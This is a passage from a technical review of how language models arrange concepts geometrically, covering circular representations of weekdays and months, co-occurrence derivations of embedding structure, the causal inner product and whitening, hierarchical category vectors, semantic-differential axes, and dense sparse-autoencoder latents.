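Not every word worked this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout reached an $R^2$ of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear readout to reach it. The 522 words don't necessarily all benefit from interference, because a linear readout would also succeed for a word that has a dimension nearly to itself. The directions for the months approached right angles at a smaller network size than those for the Roman numerals, which are rarer.

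Even words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 usually landed in the right cluster. So a concept can have a sensible position among its neighbours when the network barely represents it as distinct from them. A meaningful arrangement therefore doesn't by itself show that a model tracks each concept in it accurately.

### Circles of days and months in language models

Circles like these also exist in trained language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles.

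Engels and colleagues treat such a circle as a single feature with two dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent, and dog breeds exclude each other, so both would be reducible. The two coordinates of a position on a circle are neither independent nor mutually exclusive, so the circle is irreducible. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

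That suggests a model might arrange the days in a circle because it needs to calculate with them, whatever the text statistics are. Prieto and colleagues accept that this happens and distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. Detection doesn't require "cat" to be at any particular angle to "dog", so a meaningful arrangement has to come from correlations between features and from having fewer dimensions than features. A *value-coding* feature stores a number that the model can read off linearly, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. Plotting an angle's sine against its cosine gives a circle even if no two inputs ever occur together.

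They demonstrated the second kind with two small networks. One added whole numbers modulo 113. The other had to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so there were no correlations for the networks to pick up. The first network nevertheless learned circles and the second a map. Linear readouts recovered the coordinates of cities held out from fitting the readout, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Removing different parts of the embeddings gave these accuracies:

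| Task | Full embeddings | Only the value-coding part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction between cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Both explanations could apply to weekdays in a language model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide relevant evidence in *Spokes, not a Ring*, although they set out to test whether the points between two days mean anything. They moved the activation for a weekday steadily around the ring in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them.

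Times of day didn't fill the gaps between weekdays on the ring either. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees along the ring, about as much as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the model had to predict the hour of a train's departure, moving the weekday along the ring had almost no effect, but moving it in a direction outside the ring changed the predicted time by one to two hours. Weekday names also stayed in seven clusters in ordinary web text.

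This looks more like seven features arranged in a circle, each coding for the presence of one day, than like one continuous value, which fits the co-occurrence view rather well. A model could still do calendar arithmetic with seven separate points. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts on a circle without using the circle for the computation.

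### Deriving the geometry from word counts

The match between a circle in the data and a circle in the model could still be a coincidence. Calculating the whole shape from word counts would be more convincing. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) does this for word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that assigns each word one fixed vector.

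If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, the important quantity is approximately

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

This is zero if the two words occur near each other as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. Embedding methods such as word2vec produce vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce $M$. With a limited number of dimensions, the best approximation keeps the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An embedding is therefore close to a PCA of the co-occurrence statistics.

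For the months, $M_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. Each row of the matrix is then a shifted copy of the one before, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. If months co-occur less the further apart they are, the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalue. Its sine and cosine are the two coordinates of a circle. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially, the amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles is

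$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \pi^2 n^2 \sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly it falls off. At $\sigma = 1$, which means a distance of half a year, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first. A similar calculation for historical years, which have a beginning and an end, gives an open, rippled curve.

Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They then set all co-occurrences between two months to chance level, as if the months ignored one another, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The circle was still there, in the right order. (They left out "May" when finding the plane of the circle, because of its other meaning.)

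The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" and "beach" near "August", and these entries of the matrix far outnumber the 144 between months. So the view doesn't require two concepts to appear together, only that they occur near similar words. In general, this seems a more plausible explanation of why related words have related directions than direct co-occurrence alone.

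Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, apply the same reasoning to parallel concepts. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, which we can write as $\alpha^k = \pm 1$. Each attribute multiplies the probability that two words co-occur by a factor of its own. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If both values of every attribute are equally common,

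$$M_{ij} = \delta + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \alpha_i^k \alpha_j^k,$$

where $\gamma_k$ is larger the more attribute $k$ affects which words occur together. Apart from a constant, the vector for word $i$ then has the coordinates $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\, \alpha_i^k$. "King" and "queen" differ in the gender coordinate and no other, by $2\sqrt{\gamma_{\text{gender}}}$, and so do "man" and "woman". The two offsets are exactly equal.

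As with the months, direct co-occurrences matter little. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between the members of each pair, such as "king" with "queen", from the Wikipedia statistics, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell only slightly. In simulations, the parallels also persisted despite random noise and the deletion of 85% of the vocabulary.

The crucial assumption is that each attribute independently affects which words occur nearby. If being female changed the words found near "king" differently from those found near "man", the offset between "king" and "queen" would differ from the offset between "man" and "woman". Korchinski and colleagues say their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes organised in hierarchies.

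### Do correlations always pull directions together?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how much correlations determine the arrangement. They trained small networks with fewer dimensions than classes to say which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. They compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

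When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied widely. When classes were active in pairs, the paired directions ended up at right angles, but the rest of the arrangement could still vary. When all classes were correlated in a cycle, the arrangements were nearly identical, apart from rotation. Small input changes that fooled one network also fooled another 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with pairs and 98% with the cycle.

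That is good evidence that correlations can determine the geometry, but weaker evidence for constructive interference. Stevinson and colleagues explain their result by the opposite principle, that features that are often active together are arranged to interfere as little as possible. The right angles between paired classes fit that explanation.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. A network that lists the words in a passage can treat "December" as partial evidence of "Christmas", but a network that decides which of two active classes is stronger has to keep them distinct. Predicting the next token seems to involve both kinds of task. A model can recognise a passage about Australia from many related words, but to complete "the capital of Australia is" it has to tell Canberra from Sydney, although the two occur in much the same texts.

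Some overlaps may not reflect any relation between the features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *incidental* interference, between unrelated features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from *structural* interference, which reflects a relation such as the order of the weekdays. The paper proposes using the matrix $F = WW^T$, which doesn't depend on the order of the features, to find which features share a subspace. In its illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, which is an eigenspace of $F$ with eigenvalue 3/2. "Heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane, which is an eigenspace with eigenvalue 2.

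The method recovers the groups, but it can't by itself be used to explain why they exist. Marine biology and abstract algebra, the paper's example of two topics that rarely occur together, would also give an eigenvalue of 2 if a network stored them as an antipodal pair. Explaining the groups would require knowing how often the features are active, as well as their directions.

### From word counts to transformers

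Most of this evidence comes from autoencoders and word embeddings. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on WikiText-103 and found semantic clusters and months arranged in a circle. But they trained it to output every word that had appeared so far, which is close to what their autoencoder does. The proofs by Karkada and colleagues and by Korchinski and colleagues apply only to word embeddings.

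A transformer can rearrange its representations of concepts according to context. In Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues saw the arrangement of the months become more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. How often words occur together in text can't explain that change. It may predict a model's initial arrangement better than it predicts what later layers do.

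### Predictions for core, opposite and parallel concepts

On this view, a core concept should lie along the directions of greatest variance, because a network keeps those when it has limited dimensions. The model of Korchinski and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how the length of an attribute's offset depends on co-occurrence. If two words that agree on an attribute co-occur $1+s$ times as often as they otherwise would, and two that disagree co-occur $1-s$ times as often, then $\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+s}{1-s}$. An attribute with $s = 0.5$ produces an offset about 2.3 times as long as one with $s = 0.1$. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues does not have this effect.

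On this view, though, a concept's place in the arrangement depends on how much it affects which words occur together, which isn't quite the same as how widely it applies. "Good" and "bad" apply to almost anything, but if favourable and unfavourable restaurant reviews mention the same dishes and waiters, the distinction may affect the word counts only slightly. The theory can't account for position in the sentence, another plausible core concept, because a list of the words in a passage doesn't record their order.

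Opposites should usually be close together. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water", "weather" and "drink", and differ in perhaps one attribute. If words had eight equally strong attributes and two words differed in one, their cosine similarity in the model of Korchinski and colleagues would be $(7-1)/8 = 0.75$. By contrast, the minimal-interference view would put two words that often occur together at right angles if the space had enough dimensions.

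The cosine similarity between concepts at opposite points on a circle depends on whether one subtracts the average first. January and July, for example, point in opposite directions from the centre of the circle of months, but all months also share a component for being months. If that component is twice as long as the circle's radius, the cosine similarity between the full vectors for January and July is 0.6. After subtracting the average of the twelve months, it is −1.

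Parallel concepts should have equal offsets to the extent that the relation within each pair changes the surrounding words in the same way. The minimal-interference view predicts this only if the model happens to have shared features for royalty and gender. In the co-occurrence view, the statistics of text supply those features, and should do so even if "king" and "queen" never appear in the same passage.

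## The view that concepts are axes between opposite words

In the two views so far, each concept has its own direction, and the question is how the direction for "hot" lies relative to the one for "cold". We can also start from the difference between the two words. Temperature is then a single concept with one direction, and "hot" and "cold" are positions along it.

### The case for contrasts

The best argument for starting from differences comes from the last step of a language model, in which it chooses the next token. By then the model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a fixed *unembedding* vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$. The choice between "queen" and "king" therefore depends on

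$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

Only the difference between the two words' vectors appears here. Adding the same vector to $\gamma(y)$ for every token would change the angle between the vectors for "queen" and "king" but leave the model's predictions exactly the same. So at this point in the model, a word's vector has meaning only relative to the vectors of other words.

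Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, build a definition on such steps. For them, a binary concept is something about the output that could change while everything else stays the same, such as male versus female. Each concept has *counterfactual pairs*, which are words that differ only in that respect: king–queen, man–woman, actor–actress. The concept has a direction $\bar\gamma_W$ if, for every pair,

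$$\gamma(Y_1) - \gamma(Y_0) = \alpha\, \bar\gamma_W \quad \text{with } \alpha > 0.$$

The factor $\alpha$ can differ from pair to pair, so the steps must point the same way but can have different lengths. Parallelogram tests of word analogies also require the lengths to be equal.

A second advantage of pairs is that subtraction removes what the two words share. In a hypothetical example from Park and colleagues, French texts are mostly about men, so a classifier trained to tell texts about men from texts about women might partly detect French. Subtracting "king" from "queen" avoids this problem because both words are English.

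The same direction, $\bar\gamma_W$, is also a linear readout of the concept. If the next word is going to be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds are $\alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma_W$. To change the concept, one adds a matching vector $\bar\lambda_W$ to $\lambda(x)$. This vector must satisfy $\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0$, so that "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king", and $\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$ for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$, so that these other concepts don't change.

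Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. Male–female and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't switch to French and Russian at once.

### An inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular

Training doesn't determine whether the male–female and English–French directions are at right angles, because one can change coordinates here as freely as in the residual stream. Multiplying every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by the transpose of its inverse leaves the predictions the same but can change the angles between concept directions.

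Park and colleagues respond by choosing how to measure angles. They define a *causal inner product* as one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If you learn that a randomly drawn token is French, for example, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

The formula follows from that assumption in two steps. Suppose $d$ separable concepts have directions that form the columns of a matrix $G$, and each word's vector is a sum of these directions weighted by uncorrelated values. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = G S G^T$ for some diagonal matrix $S$, and so $G^T \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} G = S^{-1}$, which is diagonal too. All the concept directions are therefore at right angles under

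$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^T\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted once.

This is the same as measuring ordinary angles after *whitening*, which replaces each $\gamma(y)$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma)$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average over the vocabulary. Whitening shrinks directions in which words vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that the vocabulary is equally spread in every direction.

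Requiring separable concepts to be at right angles doesn't determine a unique inner product, because it leaves one free scale for each of the $d$ concepts. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among the options, so they use the simplest. The choice leaves the angles between separable concepts unchanged but affects others.

They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. Most concepts were grammatical, such as accept–accepted and album–albums. Others included small–big, country–capital and four pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the steps of all pairs but one and checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. The left-out pairs matched the average much better than random word pairs did for every concept except thing–part (for example, bus–seats).

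Most of the concepts were nearly orthogonal to one another under the causal inner product. The verb forms overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Adding the male–female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In a test over 15 such contexts, adding the vector hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

The definition does not cover every concept. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so there is no $\gamma(\text{princess})$ to subtract from. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that a concept such as truthfulness has no particular word pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" are also playing cards. The theory also applies only to the final layer, because it relies on the formula for next-token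 probabilities.

### Animals, mammals and birds

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no opposite. No two words differ only in whether they name an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to such concepts by giving "animal" a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

After whitening, this vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ should have the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all other words. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", adding the vector to a context would favour dogs over cats, so it would stand for more than being an animal. Park and colleagues scale the vector so that the dot product with each animal word equals $\lVert \ell_{\text{animal}} \rVert^2$. Every animal word is then the animal vector plus something perpendicular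 to it. The same is true of narrower categories:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The vector from mammal to bird is also perpendicular to the animal vector, because making a text more about animals shouldn't favour birds over mammals.

These right angles are between a parent category's vector and the steps from it to its subcategories, while the subcategories' own vectors overlap. If the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "bird" are at right angles to each other, and each is as long as the animal vector, then the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.5. Park and colleagues expect this overlap to cause trouble for sparse autoencoders, which look for separate "animal", "mammal" and "bird" directions. They suggest describing the space by the animal vector and the steps from it instead.

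A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, becomes a shape with one corner per value. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster by Park, Choe and colleagues, gives a condition under which the shape is a *simplex*, meaning a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. Roughly, for every way of dividing probability among the values, some context must produce it.

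To test the theory, they estimated a vector in Gemma-2B for each of 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 70% of a category's words for the estimate. The remaining words had dot products with the category's vector close to the predicted value, and random words had dot products near zero. When the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out words' dot products also fell to about zero.

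Adding the plant-to-animal step to a context raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptiles against mammals changed by an average of −0.06, but the standard deviation across the many word pairs was 1.2, so individual pairs did shift noticeably.

Both shapes have other possible explanations. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar hierarchy from how often words appear near one another. In both word2vec embeddings and language models, the largest principal components separate the broad branches of WordNet, and smaller ones separate the finer branches. This produces approximate right angles without requiring the model's concepts to be exactly orthogonal. For simplices, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that the categories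 of ordinary classification networks also end up at the corners of a simplex in the final layer, an effect known as *neural collapse*.

### Axes that correlate as human ratings do

An older and quite different tradition places concepts between opposites. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and fast–slow, a method called the *semantic differential*. The scales were far from independent, and three dimensions captured most of the variation: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Later studies found much the same three dimensions in many countries.

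In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether language models have this structure too. They used a recent survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on 32 scales. Each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale.

For the models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, they gave four prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations at layer 8 of the small model and layer 40 of the large one. They built each of the 32 axes from ten pairs of antonyms:

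$$\text{axis} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} (\text{pos}_j - \text{neg}_j).$$

For good–bad, the pairs included good–bad itself and great–terrible. Averaging is meant to cancel what is peculiar to each pair.

A word's position along an axis correlated with people's ratings on the corresponding scale. The correlation was above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. The cosine similarity between two axes also predicted how strongly the two corresponding scales correlated in the survey.

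The first three principal components accounted for over 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the small model and over 33% in the large one. If the axes had been orthogonal and equally long, three components would have accounted for 3/32, or 9.4%. If every pair of axes had the same cosine, it would have to be about 0.39 in the small model and 0.26 in the large one to produce these percentages. Random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

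The model's first component closely matched human judgments of good and bad. The second and third matched potency and activity less well. The three-dimensional subspaces agreed better as a whole, but Kozlowski and Boutyline used a comparison method that searches for the best possible match, so some of that agreement is automatic.

They also tested whether the overlaps affect behaviour. For example, they added the beautiful–ugly axis to the activation wherever "piano" appeared, scaled to a third of the activation's length, and asked the model whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". The closer two axes were to parallel, the more steering along one changed the answers on the other. This spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering also had a much smaller effect on the steered axis itself, so the difference doesn't mean that concepts are further apart in the larger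 model. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes seem to contradict the near-orthogonal concepts of Park and colleagues, but both results could be right about the concepts they cover. The results may differ partly because the two groups studied different concepts. People tend to think of kind things as soft, but whether a verb is in the past tense has little to do with whether it is in French. In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that most of their separable concepts were close to orthogonal even when they measured ordinary angles, without whitening.

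### Does whitening reveal independence or impose it?

For concepts such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, whitening can make all the difference. Suppose that words vary with a standard deviation of 3 along one coordinate and 1 along another, and that kind–cruel has the direction (3, 1) and soft–hard the direction (3, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.8. The covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the causal inner product is

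$$\frac{3 \cdot 3}{9} - \frac{1 \cdot 1}{1} = 0,$$

and after whitening the two axes are perpendicular.

That might be the correct description. If each word's vector is a kindness value times (3, 1) plus a softness value times (3, −1), and the two values are independent with a variance of one half, the covariance matrix is the one above. Whitening has then recovered two independent concepts from overlapping directions. But we can't tell from the covariance matrix whether this is true, because the matrix would be the same if the first coordinate stood for good–bad and both kindness and softness were mostly a matter of being good. In that case, whitening has shrunk something the two concepts really share.

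Human ratings can help decide, because kindness and softness ratings should be uncorrelated in the first case and correlated in the second, and they are correlated. In the earlier study *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline compared 28 axes in the token embeddings of Gemma-3 models with ratings from the same survey. Whitening lowered the average correlation between the model's word positions and the human ratings by about 20%.

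This is a problem for the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. A teacher can be kind and hard, so the concepts are separable, but words for kind things are more likely to also be words for soft things. Someone who wants to make a text kinder without making it softer may still prefer the whitened direction. A person who rates a pillow as kind is probably reporting an association rather than a belief that pillows are kind.

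*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* claims that whitening makes almost everything orthogonal. It repeats the analysis of Park and colleagues with words for emotions. Words for joy clustered around zero on a sadness axis, although one would expect them to have negative values. Categories of unrelated words, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", showed the same right angles and simplices as real categories. So did animal categories in a model with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

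Joy and sadness are arguably separable, since a farewell can be both joyful and sad. That could be a reason to expect them to be orthogonal, but it doesn't explain the toasters and penguins.

The reason is easiest to see if whitening makes all the word vectors perpendicular, with length 1. Any three words $a$, $b$ and $c$ can then be called a category, with their average, $v = (a + b + c)/3$, as its vector. Then $v \cdot a = 1/3$ and $v \cdot v = 1/3$, so $v \cdot (a - v) = 0$. The step from the category to its member $a$ is perpendicular to the category, as it is for animals and mammals, even though this category is meaningless.

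LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But if the whitened vectors are about equally long, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of them has to be about 0.015 whatever the words mean, which is roughly what random vectors would give.

Park and colleagues' paper on hierarchies includes controls for this possibility, but some are more informative than others. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that this had to happen. If "mammal" and a random category $r$ are nearly perpendicular, then $(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_r) \cdot \ell_r$ is close to $-\lVert \ell_r \rVert^2$, which is never zero. If $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ and $\ell_r$ are equally long, the cosine between $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_r$ and $\ell_r$ is about −0.71.

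The shuffled control is better. When Park and colleagues estimated parent and child from separately chosen 70% samples of their words, the right angle held in the real model but not after shuffling, where the cosine was about −0.2. With shuffled vectors, the 30% of animal words left out of the estimate don't line up with the animal direction, so the mammal vector falls roughly 30% short of the animal vector in that direction. In the real model, the left-out words still line up with it. This is evidence that "animal" is a real direction that generalises to new words, but weaker evidence that right angles are special, since they follow almost automatically once the direction generalises.

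Some of the non-zero overlaps among the 27 concepts may also result from arithmetic. Park and colleagues cite as evidence for their inner product that English–French overlaps with French–German but not with German–Spanish. The same pattern would appear if every language had its own perpendicular vector of the same length. English–French and French–German would then have a cosine of −0.5, because French occurs in both with opposite signs, and English–French and German–Spanish would have a cosine of 0. Arithmetic less easily explains an overlap between capitalisation and the language pairs that involve German, which Park and colleagues suggest reflects German's capitalised nouns.

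More recent support for the causal inner product comes from *When Language Representations Interact*, which found that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages were largely separable under it in three multilingual models. Here too, without a comparison with arbitrary word lists, it is hard to know how much of that separation comes from the languages.

On balance, near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence of whether a model represents two concepts as independent. Agreement between word pairs is much better evidence, because whitening cannot make a left-out pair such as actor–actress point in the same direction as king–queen.

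### Which statements depend on the choice of angles

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that disputes of this kind arise because the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. If two sets of activations differ only by a rotation, most people would regard them as one representation in different coordinates. It is less obvious whether stretching one direction tenfold also leaves the representation the same.

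| Changes that make no real difference | What remains meaningful |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, and shifts | Whether two steps are parallel; the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotations, uniform rescaling, and shifts | Angles between steps as well |
| Rotations and shifts | Lengths and distances as well |

If king–queen and man–woman are parallel, they stay parallel under all of these changes, and two steps that point in opposite directions continue to do so. An arbitrary invertible matrix can change a right angle between good–bad and past–present, and even uniform rescaling changes the size of an activation.

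Yao and colleagues add that researchers can't always choose freely. If the architecture allows a change that leaves the model's behaviour the same, a statement about the model must remain true after the change. In standard attention, for example, one can multiply the query vectors by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the keys they are compared with. The angle between two queries is therefore a property of a particular set of weights, not of what the model computes. Park and colleagues argue that the unembedding vectors can be changed in the same way.

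Park and colleagues also distinguish the vector used to measure a concept from the vector used to change it (the steering vector). Both are lists of $d$ numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change, and converting one into the other requires an inner product. In their experiments, they use the causal inner product to compute the steering vector as $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \bar\gamma_W$.

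Ordinary angles can still be useful in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly orthogonal in the ordinary sense, even though the training objective doesn't require it. That may be why ordinary angles worked fairly well in LLaMA-2. They did not work well in Gemma-2B, so they aren't reliable for every model.

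The spillover experiment is some evidence that ordinary angles are informative in middle layers, where Park and colleagues' formula doesn't apply. How a model answers questions about a piano doesn't depend on anyone's choice of inner product. If ordinary cosines predict those answers, the coordinates in which the model was trained can't be entirely arbitrary. A useful follow-up would test whether whitened cosines predict the answers better or worse.

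### Predictions for opposite, parallel and core concepts

On the axis view, "hot" and "cold" are opposite signs of the same direction. If $m$ is the midpoint between the two words and $v$ is the step from cold to hot, "hot" lies at $m + v/2$ and "cold" at $m - v/2$. Their cosine is −1 when measured from the midpoint, but the full vectors can be close together, as with "January" and "July".

However, any two vectors are symmetric about their midpoint, so subtracting one from the other gives an axis with one word at each end, even for unrelated words such as "teapot" and "Tuesday". Because the method partly creates the opposition, finding it for "hot" and "cold" is no evidence that the model treats them as opposites. A test of the view needs words that weren't used to define the axis. For example, "boiling" and "freezing" should differ in the same direction as "hot" and "cold", and "warm" and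 "cool" should fall between them.

Park and colleagues' later framework is less strict about opposites, because "hot" and "cold" can each have their own vector, with the axis as the difference between them. If a category has $k$ values at the corners of a regular simplex, the cosine between any two of them, measured from the centre, is $-1/(k-1)$, which gives −1 for two values, −1/2 for three and −1/3 for four. Opposites are then a category with two values, and they have the same kind of relation as mammals, birds and fish.

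Both versions define parallel pairs as sharing a direction, so they predict only that a common direction exists. For thing–part pairs, it apparently doesn't. This prediction is weaker than the co-occurrence view's prediction of equal offsets, because offsets that share a direction can still differ in length.

The two versions lead to different predictions about core concepts. If good–bad is causally separable from most other concepts, it is at right angles to them in Park and colleagues' version, and one could make a text more positive without changing much else. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's version, good–bad is part of kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and many other axes, so steering along it should also shift the text along all of them. Only in their version can words vary more along a core axis than along other axes, because Park and colleagues' version whitens the space, which gives the vocabulary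 the same spread in every direction.

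## Whether broadly relevant concepts have large activations

A core concept should get its own dimension if the interference view is right, and it should account for a large share of the variance if the co-occurrence view is right. Neither view implies much about how high a feature's value is on the tokens where it is active, which is probably what most people mean by a large activation.

A feature can account for a large share of the variance without having high values. A feature with the value 2 on half of all tokens has a mean square of $0.5 \times 2^2 = 2.0$, while one with the value 20 on one token in a thousand has a mean square of only $0.001 \times 20^2 = 0.4$.

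For two on–off features to have the same mean square, their values when active must be inversely proportional to the square root of their densities. A feature that is 500 times as rare needs a value about 22 times as high. Unless rare features are that much stronger, broad features will account for more of the variance, largely because they are active more often. It would be more surprising if broad features also had higher values when active or longer vectors.

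### Features that are active on many tokens

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied *dense* latents, which they define as sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Other researchers had suspected that these latents were an artifact of SAE training, and some had added a penalty to remove them.

To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of sparse latents, the new SAE still learned dense latents. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

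Part of the residual stream is therefore active on a large share of tokens, but each dense latent doesn't necessarily match one feature of the model. When several features are active together most of the time, an SAE can reconstruct their sum from many different sets of directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that their dense latents may span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions. They also suspect that some dense latents combine many sparse features.

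Most of the densest latents come in opposite pairs. With $e_i$ as the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ as its decoder vector, the *antipodality score* is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(e_i, e_j)\, \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

For example, two latents score 0.90 if the cosine between their encoders and the cosine between their decoders are both −0.95. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs of a different type.

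This is probably because the SAE has split signed quantities into two latents each, since its latents can't be negative. If the two never overlap, each can be active on at most about half of all tokens, even though the quantity has a value on nearly every token. In that case, the density of a single latent understates how broad the feature is.

### How many dense latents are core concepts?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could interpret into six groups.

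| Group | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context | Whichever topic is current in this text | Steering moves the continuation towards that topic |
| Entropy | How uncertain the next-token prediction is | Removing the direction changes the uncertainty |
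| Initial letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a first letter |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as against words like "the" | Word class predicts activity with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance) |
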